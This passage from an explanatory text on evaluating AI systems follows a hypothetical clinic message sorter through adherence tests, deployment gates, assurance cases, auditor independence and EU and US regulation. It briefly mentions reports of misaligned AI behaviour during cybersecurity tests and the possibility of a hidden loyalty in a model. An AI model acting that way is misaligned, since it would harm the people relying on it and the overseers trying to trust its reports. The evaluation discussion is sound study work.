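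Both kinds of document also leave many trade-offs open. In 2025, Anthropic gave twelve models from four developers scenarios that set one value against another, such as social equity against business effectiveness, and found many cases where the models' responses differed. Such disagreement can indicate a gap in a specification. But Xie and colleagues point out that it may also come from differences in training, and that a rule can be faulty even when all the models resolve it in the same way.

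The larger limitation for a buyer is that these documents describe only behaviour, so the clinics cannot learn from them how soon a nurse will phone. Chan suggests that companies that adapt a model for a particular use could write more informative specifications than the original developer, because they know the field and have more reason to be specific about it.

### Whether models follow their specifications

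Outside researchers made the first systematic check, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It tested 16 models with 20 generated prompts for each statement in three developers' documents. The main standard, a deliberately modest one, was that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own document when the developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%, although Google's document was a 2022 set of rules for an older chatbot. The researchers selected prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so these percentages do not predict how often the models break the rules in ordinary use.

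Some low scores came from bad wording in the specification. OpenAI's document required models to respond to imminent danger with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges therefore marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though those instructions could have saved a life. An assessor who measured only adherence would have counted the more useful answer as a failure.

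*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI released in March 2026, with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median grade was at least 6. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model that did the grading therefore scored highest. People had reviewed the grading notes for each prompt, which reduces the risk of bias but does not eliminate it. Some of the improvement is unsurprising because OpenAI had changed the Model Spec after training the older models.

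The test gives only a rough picture because it has fewer than three prompts per clause, and most are simple everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test does not weight prompts by importance or by how often the requests occur. A model that obeyed every rule about style but broke a few about self-harm could still score well.

Anthropic's test focuses on cases where its constitution calls for something different from what any well-behaved model would do. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, an investigator model builds these cases from 40 areas of the constitution, and each transcript gets a score from −3, for a clear violation, to +3. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high. In its September report on two newer models, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from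 misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Both reports can be right, because staged situations may not resemble what an agent does over a long job with real tools.

Chan proposes that developers report results for every behaviour in their specifications, before and after release, along with serious violations and the processes meant to prevent them. This would fill some obvious gaps. But Chan doubts that readers could learn much from the difference between 95% and 98% adherence, and notes that a developer is unlikely to publish a specification that discloses objectionable behaviour, such as a hidden loyalty.

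### Criticisms and replies

Chan warns that pressure to publish adherence results could lead developers to blur their specifications or leave out the behaviours they find difficult. Outcome statements could become vague or incomplete for the same reason. An assessor can reject any statement that doesn't say what result would count as failure, which takes about a minute to check. This works less well for behaviour that depends on balancing two principles, where some vagueness is unavoidable.

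Another criticism is that the people who write the statement usually want the project to go ahead. A manager who chose the sorter might set the failure threshold at 65% when the teams without it already reach 70%. Outsiders would struggle to write it alone, though. Recital 93 of the AI Act reasonably notes that deployers know best how they will use a system and whom it will affect. The manager could write the first draft, and someone with no stake in the purchase could set the threshold and measure the baseline. Patients' representatives should also have a say. The Act's recitals suggest involving such groups but do not require it.

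The most serious weakness is that few people later compare the statements of intended consequences with the results. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) names several Canadian agencies that have completed the government's questionnaire, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and describes how the government has revised it. However, a completed questionnaire does not show that the expected benefits arrived.

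Experience with other compulsory assessments is not encouraging. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

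Buckley (1991) compared predictions in Australian environmental impact assessments with later measurements and found an average accuracy of 44% among the important predictions that were precise enough to test. Accuracy was lower where the impact turned out worse than predicted. These results are a reason to distrust forecasts, but also to write them precisely, because Buckley could not have measured the errors in vague ones.

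In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue more generally against relying on transparency, because seeing a system is not the same as understanding it or being able to govern it. Disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act. An organisation can also hide important facts in a mass of documents, and a system may change after someone has inspected it. Ananny and Crawford would rather hold the whole arrangement of people and technology to account than look inside the algorithm.

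Much of their argument supports recording consequences, because how long a patient waits depends on the whole arrangement. The objection about power is harder to answer. A patient who reads that the sorter missed its target cannot switch it off, and may have no other clinic to go to. The clinics should therefore publish the result and also name someone who has to act on it. The lead nurse is the obvious choice because she can already switch the sorter off. If 76% of urgent patients are getting a call within the hour after 12 weeks, she should not need anyone's permission to switch it off.

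## Turning the four criteria into a deployment decision

The clinics have to decide whether to switch the sorter on, although the lead nurse can switch it off after 12 weeks. So far, the sorter catches 90% of urgent messages, but only 81% after nurses reword them. It seems to do worse in Spanish, and readers can use only 24 of the 40 items that its documentation should contain. The clinics could decide by setting a minimum for each criterion, averaging the scores, or writing out an argument.

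### Gates

A *gate* is a minimum on one criterion that a system must meet whatever its other results. The clinics might set these four:

| Criterion | Gate | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Every part of the task statement is complete, and someone handles each exclusion | Complete | Pass |
| Performance | The whole 95% interval for recall is above 85% | 86–94% | Pass |
| Robustness | Recall drops by at most 5 points after rewording, and by at most 3 for any common way of writing | 9 points after rewording; 8 for heavy abbreviations | Fail |
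| Transparency | Readers can use at least half of the required items | 60% | Pass |

Failing any one criterion rules out deployment, so the sorter is not deployed. The vendor knows what to fix and can't compensate for the failure with better documentation.

However, each added gate raises the chance of rejecting a good system. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each gate, and the results are independent, it has an 81% chance of passing all four but only a 54% chance of passing twelve. Retesting gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. With a 5% chance on each attempt, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The clinics should therefore keep the list of gates short, limit the number of retests and use new messages each time.

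### Weighted averages

To calculate an average, the clinics turn each result into a score *s* and give it a weight *w*:

*A* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄, where the weights add up to 1.

Suppose they score each criterion out of 100, weight the four equally and require an average of 80. The task gets 100 because the statement is complete. Performance gets 90 for recall, robustness gets 81 for recall after rewording, and transparency gets 60 for the share of usable items. The average is 82.75, so the sorter passes, although it failed at the gate on the same evidence.

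It would also have passed with much worse robustness. Recall after rewording could fall to 70%, missing 60 of 200 emergencies, and the average would still be 80. If the vendor persuaded the clinics to give credit for documentation items merely for being present, transparency would rise to 90, and recall after rewording could fall to 40%. Each extra point for documentation would offset a lost point of recall, a trade nobody at the clinics would accept if the vendor proposed it openly.

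The result also depends on how the clinics convert measurements into scores. They could score robustness as 100 if recall doesn't fall and 0 if it falls by five points or more. The sorter would then get 0 for robustness and 62.5 overall, and fail.

An average is still a reasonable way to rank products that have passed every gate, because the clinics can accept trade-offs among the remaining differences. It works best when the scores share a meaningful unit, such as the earlier cost scale for misses and false alarms.

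### Reasoned cases

The gates stopped the sorter without considering what happens to patients if the clinics keep their present method. Suppose that 62% of urgent patients got a call within the hour last year. On the earlier assumptions about staff, the sorter would raise that to 88.5%. Even if every patient wrote like the nurses' reworded messages, the share would be

0.81 × 0.95 + 0.19 × 0.30 = 82.7%.

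Rejecting the sorter could therefore leave patients worse off. A *reasoned case*, which engineers usually call a safety case or an assurance case, can include this kind of comparison. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two and includes answers to the main objections.

The clinics might claim that version 3.2 is fit for a 12-week trial on English messages, provided that nurses keep reading the unflagged ones during the day. Spanish messages would go straight to a nurse until the clinics have tested the system on more of them. If nurses stopped reading unflagged messages, the calculation above would give 77%, below the clinics' failure threshold of 80%. The clinics would therefore have to check the portal's logs every week to see how soon nurses open those messages.

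A team can write a persuasive case for something it has already decided to do. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case should have identified the hazard. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

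It seems best to use all three methods in order, starting with gates, then a reasoned case, then an average. A failed gate stops the original plan. A reasoned case can then support a narrower plan with stated conditions, if someone other than the project's sponsor signs it. The average is only for choosing among several remaining products.

### Who sets the thresholds

The 85% gate for recall was not a round number that someone liked. The clinics want at least 80% of urgent patients to get a call within the hour, and they can work backwards from that. If *T* is the target, and *a* and *u* are again the shares of flagged and missed urgent messages that staff answer in time, recall has to be at least

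*r* = (*T* − *u*) / (*a* − *u*).

When *a* is 95%, the minimum is 77% if *u* is 30% and 84% if *u* is zero. The clinics chose the cautious assumption and rounded up.

Other grounds for a threshold are weaker but still useful. The present method sets a minimum, since few people would want a system that does worse than the nurses. But even at the same error rate, the sorter's errors can be worse, because a nurse who overlooks one odd phrase may notice it the next day, while the sorter may miss the same phrase at every clinic until someone updates it. Staffing also limits the threshold, because there is no point in requiring a recall that produces more flags than nurses can read. The test also has to be precise enough for the threshold. If its uncertainty is five points either way, it can't reliably show whether a system is within a tolerance of two points.

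Article 15 of the AI Act sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy or robustness, so someone at the clinics has to choose them. The vendor knows what is technically achievable but benefits from low thresholds. Nurses know how much work a flag creates, and senior clinicians can judge how much harm a delay does. Patients bear the risk and should have a say in how much of it is acceptable. The board responsible for the service should make the final choice in writing before anyone sees the results.

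### Fraunhofer's procedure

Poretschkin and colleagues build the Fraunhofer catalogue around written reasoning, with fixed steps that make the difficult parts harder to skip. For each of the six dimensions, the assessor first determines the *protection requirements*, meaning how much damage the system could do if it fell short there. If they are low, the assessor can stop assessing that dimension. Otherwise, the assessor moves on to its risk areas. Reliability, for example, has five: ordinary cases, robustness, catching the model's errors, estimating uncertainty, and keeping control as things change.

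The developer analyses the risks in each area, sets objectives, and chooses criteria for deciding whether it has met them. It then documents its measures under four headings. For the sorter's robustness, the measures might be:

- *Data:* add training messages with abbreviations and unusual descriptions of pain.
- *AI component:* retrain the model and repeat the rewording test.
- *Embedding:* have the surrounding software send heavily abbreviated messages to a nurse.
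- *Operation:* have a clinician reread 500 unflagged messages a week.

The assessor judges the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after these measures. Suppose the retrained sorter loses six points instead of nine when messages are reworded. That still exceeds the five-point tolerance, but the software now passes the worst messages to a nurse. The assessor has to decide whether this is good enough for a system with a high need for protection, and explain the decision.

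After summarising each dimension, the assessor finishes by judging all six together, because a measure that improves one can harm another. For example, the vendor may want to train on 50,000 more patient messages, which would improve reliability but weaken data protection. There is no formula for how much privacy to give up for a point of recall. But the clinics might avoid most of the conflict by having nurses write realistic messages instead, an option the assessor could easily miss by looking at each dimension separately.

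Poretschkin and colleagues point out that quality criteria depend heavily on the context of use. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same sorter, so a buyer should read the assessors' reasons as well as their verdicts.

### A third-party assurance framework

Kim and colleagues borrow the terms "audit" and "assurance" from business accounting, where an audit checks a company's records and assurance also covers the processes that produced them. In their usage, an AI audit mostly examines results after deployment and finds fault. Assurance runs throughout development, covers both process and results, and is meant to lead to improvements.

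The framework has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage, from leaders and developers to end users and the people affected. An interview protocol lists questions for each group. The assessor then fills in a *maturity matrix*, a rubric for comparing the system with best practice at every stage, and uses a template to write a report with recommendations. For the sorter, the assessor might learn from the interviews that nobody asked the nurses about abbreviations before the vendor trained the model, which would help explain the eight-point loss.

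The researchers tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. They also found that it needs to be flexible and that the timing of an assessment matters.

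This evidence is encouraging but limited. The research team applied the framework itself, so the two trials do not show how well other people could use it, and the experts could only judge how useful it looked. Kim and colleagues define effectiveness as a causal link between using the approach and the desired effects, such as finding faults. Establishing that link would require comparing similar systems with and without the framework. They acknowledge the need for larger and longer studies.

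They also did not test whether a better process leads to a better system. They take this as a widely accepted premise, and it is plausible, but a vendor could follow every recommended practice and still produce a sorter that loses nine points after rewording. A high maturity rating should therefore not override a failed gate. It is more useful for predicting whether the vendor will manage to fix the fault.

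### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for organisations that want to design their own assessments, and it accepted comments until 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the method's four stages. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method produces a set of *Events* and *Tools* that generate data on *Blocks*, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests.

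The order of the stages is the most useful part. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights calls the first stage "articulate and organize", in which the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. In "define and construct", it decides what to measure and builds the assessment. It then carries out the measurements and interprets the evidence.

The clinics' objective would be to call urgent patients sooner. From this they might derive three Blocks: recall, the delay before a nurse opens a flagged message, and the time until the call. The Events could be the rewording test, the silent run and a trial with a few nurses, and the Tools could include the portal's logs and a questionnaire. The clinics could drop any Event that produced no data on a Block, and if a Block had no Event, they would find that gap before spending money on tests.

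The commentary warns that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Starting from objectives makes this less likely, but a team can still choose objectives that its product already meets.

The clinics can use the TEVV-Athlon to collect the evidence and then apply their own gates to it. They should not copy the scoring of the decathlon, which the name recalls, because it lets a good long jump make up for a poor 1,500 metres.

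### Independence and access

Any of these procedures can give a misleading result if the assessor has a reason to be lenient or cannot see enough of the system. Kim and colleagues note that internal auditors may have a conflict of interest, while outside ones may lack access to critical data. The vendor's engineers, for example, can inspect everything in the sorter but want it to sell. A consultant has less at stake but may see only the flags.

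Hiring an outside assessor does not guarantee independence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual arrangement, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers changed how some factories got their auditors, including who paid them, and had other people check the auditors' work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. An assessor picked by an AI vendor has much the same incentive as the auditors the factories chose.

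The clinics' board could appoint the assessor for a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the verdict. The contract with the vendor should give the assessor the underlying scores, the logs, the version history, a copy of the system to test and the right to report bad results. If the vendor refuses access to something, the report should list it as untested.

Government assessors can face pressure too. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US centre for AI safety, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Such contact makes a favourable result harder to trust if the White House wants the product to succeed, although it does not show that anyone changed a result.

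### The European route

In the EU, the formal version of this decision is a *conformity assessment*, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements before selling it. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and AI in regulated products generally goes through the product's existing procedure. If the sorter counts as a listed system for triaging patients, the vendor would probably assess its own work, and the clinics could not take the CE mark as evidence of an independent test.

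*Harmonised standards* should make the requirements more concrete. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. According to the European Parliament, the organisations missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025.

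The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the change, also mentions delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. Together, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

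One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has since arrived, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first in support of the Act. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that it corresponds to Article 17, which concerns how a provider manages its work. Following it therefore gives a vendor no presumption that its sorter is accurate or robust enough.

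Standards for those two criteria are further off. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a project on accuracy, EN 18229-4, that began on 4 August 2026, and DIN lists another on robustness, EN 18229-5, with the same start date. The first harmonised standard took 41 months from the Commission's request. If these took as long, they would arrive in early 2030, after both legal dates. They may well go faster, because the 2023 request already covered accuracy and robustness. Still, a vendor that has to comply in December 2027 should not wait for an official number.

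Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. By October, the Commission had not requested any. It points providers to the code of practice, which does not create the same presumption of conformity.

The way these standards are developed is also disputed. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes, yet their documents will influence what counts as accurate or robust enough across the EU. The Ombudsman's inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency in the process ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)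 still called for more openness. That call seems right, because if a standard eventually specifies how much recall a system may lose, patients have as much interest in it as vendors do.

### The American voluntary framework

The US federal government has taken a different approach to the most advanced models, with a voluntary testing framework that resulted from an executive order of 2 June 2026. Under the order, the government asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with it before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that the tests concern cybersecurity, particularly whether a model can carry out attacks.

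The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) added that the testing metrics and starting date were also missing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found no change by 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

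European providers thus have public, binding requirements that contain no numbers. The American framework may contain numbers, but it is neither public nor binding. There is good reason to keep the test items secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and details of successful attacks could help criminals. Those reasons don't apply to the thresholds or the procedure, and without these, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that passed met a demanding standard or an easy one. Publishing them would make little difference to the clinics, because a test of hacking ability provides no evidence about whether a model misses heart attacks.

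### When to assess again

An approval applies to one version of a system doing one task in one setting. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented it at the time of the original assessment.

The clinics need a more practical rule, because repeating every test after every change would exhaust everyone. They could match the tests to the change:

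| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or cut-off, or new instructions to a general-purpose model | Performance and robustness tests on new messages |
| A new group of patients, such as those of a cancer hospital | The task statement, performance tests for that group and a silent run |
| New portal software or a new nursing rota | Load tests and a trial with nurses |
| New medical advice that changes what is urgent | Labels for the affected messages, then performance tests |
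| A serious incident | An investigation, then whichever tests should have caught the fault |
| No known change for a year | A smaller version of the full assessment |

They should not rely on routine monitoring to detect changes. Testing each new version before it goes live is much safer. A clinician who rereads 500 unflagged messages a week will find about one missed emergency on average. Four or more misses in a week would be a sensible alarm threshold, since chance alone produces that many only about one week in 40. But if an update doubled the number of misses, the alarm would go off in only about one week in six. By then, hundreds of urgent messages could have gone unflagged.

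Small changes can also add up. Suppose the vendor updates the sorter every month, and the clinics accept any version whose recall is within one point of the previous one. Twelve updates that each lowered recall by half a point would all pass, but together they would reduce it from 90% to 84%, below the original gate. The clinics should therefore compare every new version with the one they first approved, and keep a working copy of that version so they can go back to it.
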